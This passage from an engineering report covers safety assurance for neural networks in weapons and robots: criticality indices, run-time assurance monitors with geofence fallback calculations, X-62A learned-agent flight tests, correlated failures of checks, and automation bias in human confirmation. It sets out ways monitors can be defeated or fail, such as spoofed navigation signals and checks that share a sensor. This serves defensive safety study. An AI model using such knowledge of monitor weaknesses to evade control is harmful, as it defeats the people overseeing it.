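The rating would be high whether the developer had checked the data carefully or hardly at all, so it gives developers little incentive to do the AI tasks. If every network gets the same high rating, officials may come to treat their signature as routine. Nagy and Sivapragasam list among the stakeholders a program manager who accepts the safety risk under pressure to meet a military requirement, and a user who assumes the system is safe. Users' concurrence means little if nobody explains to them what is missing.

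The two routes work better together. The program can get approval for the added AI tasks, complete them, and still record the review of the weights as incomplete. For the seeker, the official would then see that engineers had reviewed the inference code, that recognition fell to 81 percent when neither nose nor chin was visible, and that nobody could rule out unrequested behavior in the weights.

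## Limiting what the network controls

A weapons program can also redesign the weapon so that the network no longer needs the strictest rigor tasks. Until engineers have new ways to analyze learned functions, Nagy and Sivapragasam judged in 2021, the "most effective way" to gain confidence in them is to make them less significant for safety. A program can do this by giving the network less control or making its mistakes less harmful.

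The index changes only when the potential harm falls substantially. If the network acts alone, the index is 1 for both catastrophic and critical hazards, and becomes 3 only when the hazard is marginal. A locked container might protect a stranger from the contents of the delivery robot's package. But the packages are also valuable, and losing one worth $10 million or more would be catastrophic by itself.

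Giving the network less control is usually more practical. In a redundant, fault-tolerant design (control category 3), with independent protections around the network, the index for catastrophic harm changes from 1 to the less strict 2. The four close readings of code (DP-11, DP-12, IP-7 and IP-11) and MC/DC (TP-7) are then no longer required.

The remaining LOR-2 tasks include tracing code to requirements, condition/decision coverage and design analysis, and these are no easier to apply to the seeker's weights. The protections also need their own rigor tasks, because a recognition error becomes a mishap if they fail. A careful weapons program would do the full set of LOR-1 tasks on the protections, which is possible if they are ordinary code.

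Nagy and Sivapragasam warn that category 3 is harder to reach with a network than with other software. The network is often the only part of the system that examines the sensor data and acts on it, so the program has to add a second part that can do both.

### The run-time assurance pattern

Run-time assurance is a design in which verified software supervises an unverified function during operation and intervenes before it causes harm. Hobbs, Heiner and colleagues (2022), in *Systems Theoretic Process Analysis of a Run Time Assured Neural Network Control*, describe it for a network that flies an aircraft. The design has four parts:

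- **An untrusted function.** The network proposes a command.
- **A monitor.** Conventionally verified software compares the state of the vehicle, and the proposed command if it is available in time, with a safety limit.
- **A switching rule.** This determines when the monitor's command replaces the network's.
- **A safe fallback.** This is an action that keeps the vehicle within the limit, such as a level turn.

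The switching rule can take several forms. A simple switch runs a planned maneuver and then returns control to the network. A filter changes the network's command only as much as the limit requires. A latched design withholds control from the network until the vehicle meets a set condition, which prevents rapid switching.

### A geographic limit

Suppose a network flies an aircraft that must not cross a boundary. A monitor that waited until the aircraft reached the boundary would be too late, so it has to calculate whether the fallback would still work. Singletary, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Guardrails in the Sky*, use a level 180-degree turn as the fallback. Its radius is

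R = V² ÷ (g × tan φ)

where V is the speed, g is the acceleration due to gravity and φ is the bank angle. At 200 meters per second and a bank of 60°, the radius is about 2.4 kilometers. An aircraft heading straight for the boundary gets that much closer before it is flying parallel to it. Allowing 3 seconds to roll into the turn adds 0.6 kilometers, so the monitor has to act about 3 kilometers out. At twice the speed, the distance is about 10.6 kilometers.

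The monitor repeats these steps many times a second:

1. Read the aircraft's position, speed and heading.
2. Calculate the path it would follow if it started the fallback turn now.
3. Find the point on that path closest to the boundary.
4. Pass on the network's command if that point is inside the boundary by a set margin. Otherwise, start the turn.

Engineers can trace, review and test every line of this code. The calculation does not depend on how the network works, so retraining the network does not weaken the evidence for the boundary. It depends on an accurate position and on the aircraft turning as the calculation's model predicts. An enemy who falsifies satellite navigation signals could defeat the monitor unless it has another source of position.

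Singletary and colleagues flew their version, called Guardrails, on a modified F-16 in September 2024. Guardrails gradually blends the fallback into the pilot's commands instead of switching to it. Over five flights and 14 test points, a human pilot tried to break limits on position, altitude and load. The aircraft stayed inside the boundary and between 18,700 and 22,700 feet. The load briefly exceeded its 4 g limit by a fraction of a g because the aircraft responds to commands with a slight delay. Singletary and colleagues still counted all 14 test points as successes. A weapon program should set the monitored limit some way inside the real one to allow for such delays.

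These flights did not test a learned controller. *Collision Avoidance and Geofencing for Fixed-wing Aircraft with Control Barrier Functions* (2024) describes a related monitor supervising a neural-network controller, but only in simulation.

### Learned pilots on the X-62A

The same modified F-16, the X-62A VISTA, has also flown under the control of learned agents. The US Air Force Test Pilot School uses the two-seat aircraft to test experimental flight controls. Its safety system dates from the late 1990s and monitors more than 200 limits, according to the aviation news service The Air Current. When the aircraft approaches a limit, a "safety trip" disconnects the experimental controller, stabilizes the aircraft and gives control to a safety pilot on board. The school left this system unchanged when it installed the agents.

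The agents first flew in December 2022. The Air Force Research Laboratory reported 12 flights that month, shared between its own program and DARPA's Air Combat Evolution program. The laboratory's agents fought a simulated opponent at long range, while DARPA's practiced dogfighting against simulated aircraft.

DARPA's program made 21 test flights between December 2022 and September 2023 (DefenseScoop, 2024). By the end, an agent was dogfighting against a real F-16 flown by a human pilot. Kohler (2024), in *USAF Test Pilot School and DARPA announce breakthrough in aerospace machine learning*, writes that the aircraft came within 2,000 feet of each other at 1,200 miles per hour. If that was their closing speed, they were little more than a second apart, which would have left a safety pilot almost no time to react to a wrong turn. The safety pilots did not have to disengage the agent during the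 dogfights. Kohler does not report how often the automatic trips intervened across the 21 flights, so it is unclear how much the agents depended on them.

The team changed more than 100,000 lines of flight-critical software over those flights, an average of nearly 5,000 per flight. The Air Force Research Laboratory says the safety trips let its engineers update an agent and fly it again within hours. The school's chief test pilot told The Air Current that every test had been "low risk", meaning no riskier than normal F-16 flying. In *The AI Test Force*, Prince quotes the school's commandant as saying that the aircraft could test immature software that "may perform poorly" without really endangering the crew.

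The flights also exposed differences between simulation and reality, which DARPA (2023) described as expected. It reported no major problems. According to The Aviationist (2026), Lockheed Martin and students at the school trained an agent to evade missiles in a 2026 project and tested algorithms that measure how closely an agent's real flights match its simulated ones. This measurement could warn testers that their simulation results no longer apply, but it would not by itself keep the aircraft safe.

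The X-62A is good evidence that a fixed set of limits can make it safe to fly a network nobody fully understands. But the limits concern how the aircraft flies, so an agent could respect all 200 while pursuing the wrong aircraft. A missile also lacks the X-62A's safety pilot, who can take over when a limit is tripped.

Two tests in April 2026 moved closer to weapon use. In HAVE HEAT, an agent used live data from an infrared sensor to intercept a T-38 jet. Lockheed Martin's *Skunk Works® Advances Sensor-Powered AI Fighter Intercept* (2026) reports 27 intercepts in eight flights. DefenseScoop's *Air Force expands autonomous flight tests with live, AI-enabled intercepts* (2026) reports that earlier tests had relied heavily on simulated sensor data. None of the public accounts describes testing whether the agent could tell the T-38 from an aircraft it should not intercept.

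In the other test, HAVE HOLIDAYS, testers installed an agent from an outside supplier and tried stronger safety rules that keep autonomous aircraft within user-set limits, according to Kohler in *X-62 VISTA sets precedents with Mission Systems Upgrades*. The Air Force does not appear to have published how the new rules work. Such rules are well suited to an outside supplier's agent because the buyer may know little about how the supplier trained it.

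### Recognition has no simple monitor

A geographic monitor works because a few lines of arithmetic can determine whether the aircraft is inside the boundary, but there is no comparable calculation for checking whether the person in a picture is the delivery robot's recipient.

A second network could check the first, but it would make mistakes too. The National Academies make the same point about software that detects novel objects. A network learns only the features it needs for its training task. If a new kind of object differs from familiar ones in some other feature, the network may represent them the same way, and the detector then can't tell them apart.

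Conventional code can still answer narrower questions. The examples below are invented.

| Check on the seeker's choice | Errors it can stop | Errors it misses |
|---|---|---|
| The person is within 100 m of the agreed meeting point | Strangers elsewhere on the route | Strangers at the meeting point |
| A range sensor gives a height within 5 cm of the recipient's | Children and much taller adults | Look-alikes of similar height |
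| The recipient's radio tag sends the right code | Almost anyone without the tag | A thief who has the tag |

The first check reduces the number of strangers the robot could choose, which gives the seeker fewer chances to be wrong. If the seeker wrongly accepts one stranger in 1,000, independently each time, and examines 40 strangers along the route, the chance of at least one wrong acceptance is 3.9 percent. If the first check leaves only five of them eligible, the chance falls to 0.5 percent, even though the seeker's error rate per stranger is the same.

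Designers need to plan the fallback as carefully as the check. The robot can stop and keep the package, or it can wait and take another look. The National Academies recommend responding to uncertainty this way, and give the example of a car that slows down and approaches an unclear object until its cameras can identify it. A missile can't stop, and every second it spends looking again reduces its time to turn away. Its fallback might be to fly to an empty area without arming its warhead, but this works only if it always has enough fuel to reach one.

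Hobbs and colleagues analyze such designs by listing the ways a command can be unsafe. Their categories, applied to the robot's "stop" command, give these hazards.

| Fault in the "stop" command | Possible result |
|---|---|
| Missing | The robot gives the package to a stranger |
| Issued in the wrong situation | The robot stops in front of a moving truck |
| Too late | The stranger already has the package |
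| Too short | The robot stops for one unclear picture, then continues toward the stranger |

A latched stop would prevent the last fault. The second fault shows that even stopping can be unsafe, so the fallback needs its own hazard analysis.

### The independence calculation

The value of any check depends on how often it misses the network's errors:

undetected error rate = network's error rate × share of its errors that the check misses

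Suppose the network makes an error once in 100 encounters and the check misses one error in 100. If the check's misses are independent of the network's errors, an error gets through once in 10,000 encounters. But if both rely on the same camera, the check might miss half of the network's errors, and one would get through once in 200 encounters, even though the design looks redundant on a diagram.

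The same check can produce both figures. In this invented example, mist affects 2 percent of encounters.

| Condition | Share of encounters | Network errs | Check misses | Undetected errors, as a share of all encounters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | 98% | 0.2% | 1% of errors | 0.002% |
| Mist | 2% | 40% | 62% of errors | 0.496% |
| Overall | 100% | 1.0% | 50% of errors | 0.498% |

A developer who tested only in clear air would find that the check missed one error in 100, and might multiply that by the network's overall error rate to claim one undetected error in 10,000. The real rate is about 50 times higher, because most of the network's errors occur in mist, where the check also often fails. Similarly, Knight and Leveson found that separately written programs tend to fail on the same inputs.

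The program therefore has to test the check on the network's actual errors. To show with 95 percent confidence that the check misses fewer than 1 percent of them, testers need 299 errors, and the check must catch them all. A network that errs once in 100 encounters takes about 29,900 encounters to make that many errors. Showing directly that the combined system fails less than once in 10,000 encounters takes about the same number. The check makes the weapon safer if it works, but it does little to reduce the testing needed to prove that.

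Sensing methods that use different physical information are less likely to fail together. For instance, radar or a radio tag may work in mist that obscures a camera's view. Engineers should also check for shared power supplies, clocks and navigation data.

The criticality index does not measure any of this. A program could add a second camera network, claim category 3 and drop the code-level tasks, even though half the errors would still get through. A review board should require a measured miss rate before it accepts that the protections are independent.

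### Human confirmation as a check

A person who confirms the network's choice acts as a monitor and needs time, information and independence. The time available depends on the weapon. The figures below are invented.

| Step | Delivery robot | Missile |
|---|---|---|
| Distance at recognition | 30 m | 3,000 m |
| Speed | 1.5 m/s | 300 m/s |
| Time until arrival | 20 s | 10 s |
| Time to send the picture and the reply | 1 s | 2 s |
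| Time needed to stop or turn away | 2 s | 4 s |
| Time left for the decision | 17 s | 4 s |

An operator with seventeen seconds may be able to compare a face with a photograph, but one with four seconds barely has time to look at the picture and will probably have to accept the network's output.

What happens if the operator does nothing also matters. If the robot needs a "yes" before it hands over the package, a jammed radio link stops the delivery. If it continues unless someone says "no", jamming removes the check without stopping the robot. Category 3 requires something else to complete the command, and only the first arrangement meets that requirement. The category also requires redundant protections, which a single operator may not provide.

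An operator who sees only the label "recipient, 94 percent" has no information except the network's conclusion. Showing the camera picture helps, but mist can mislead both the operator and the network. A view from another sensor is a more independent check. The operator could also identify the person before seeing the network's answer, which takes longer but prevents that answer from influencing the operator's judgment.

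Experiments give good reason to worry about that influence. In *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?* (1999), Skitka, Mosier and Burdick gave some participants in a simulated flight task a computer aid that was very reliable but not perfect. Participants without the aid did better at monitoring. Those with the aid missed events when it failed to alert them, and followed its wrong advice even when fully reliable instruments contradicted it. The capture-the-flag experiments by Siu and colleagues found a similar tendency to approve. Neither study tested weapon crews, whose training might make them more careful.

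Training can also have the opposite effect. In March 2003 a US Patriot battery classified a British Tornado as an anti-radar missile and shot it down, killing both of the aircraft's crew. Neither the electronic identification check nor the battery's operators stopped the error. The battery had queried the aircraft's identification equipment and received no reply, and the British board of inquiry noted that Patriot crews were trained to react quickly and to trust the system.

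A more accurate network may make overreliance worse. If the network errs once in 100 choices, an operator who confirms 20 a day sees a wrong one about every five days. If it errs once in 10,000, the operator sees one about every 500 days and gets almost no practice rejecting them. The program can insert known errors into exercises and count how many the operator catches. Catching 59 out of 59 would show, with 95 percent confidence, that the operator misses fewer than 5 percent of such errors under those conditions.

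For the delivery robot, the strongest design would probably combine an operator's approval with the radio tag's signal. Ordinary code would release the package only after receiving both, and the seeker would just steer the robot toward a likely person. A weapon can't use a tag to confirm its target, because an enemy won't carry one. Tags can help it avoid friendly forces but not civilians, who don't carry them either.
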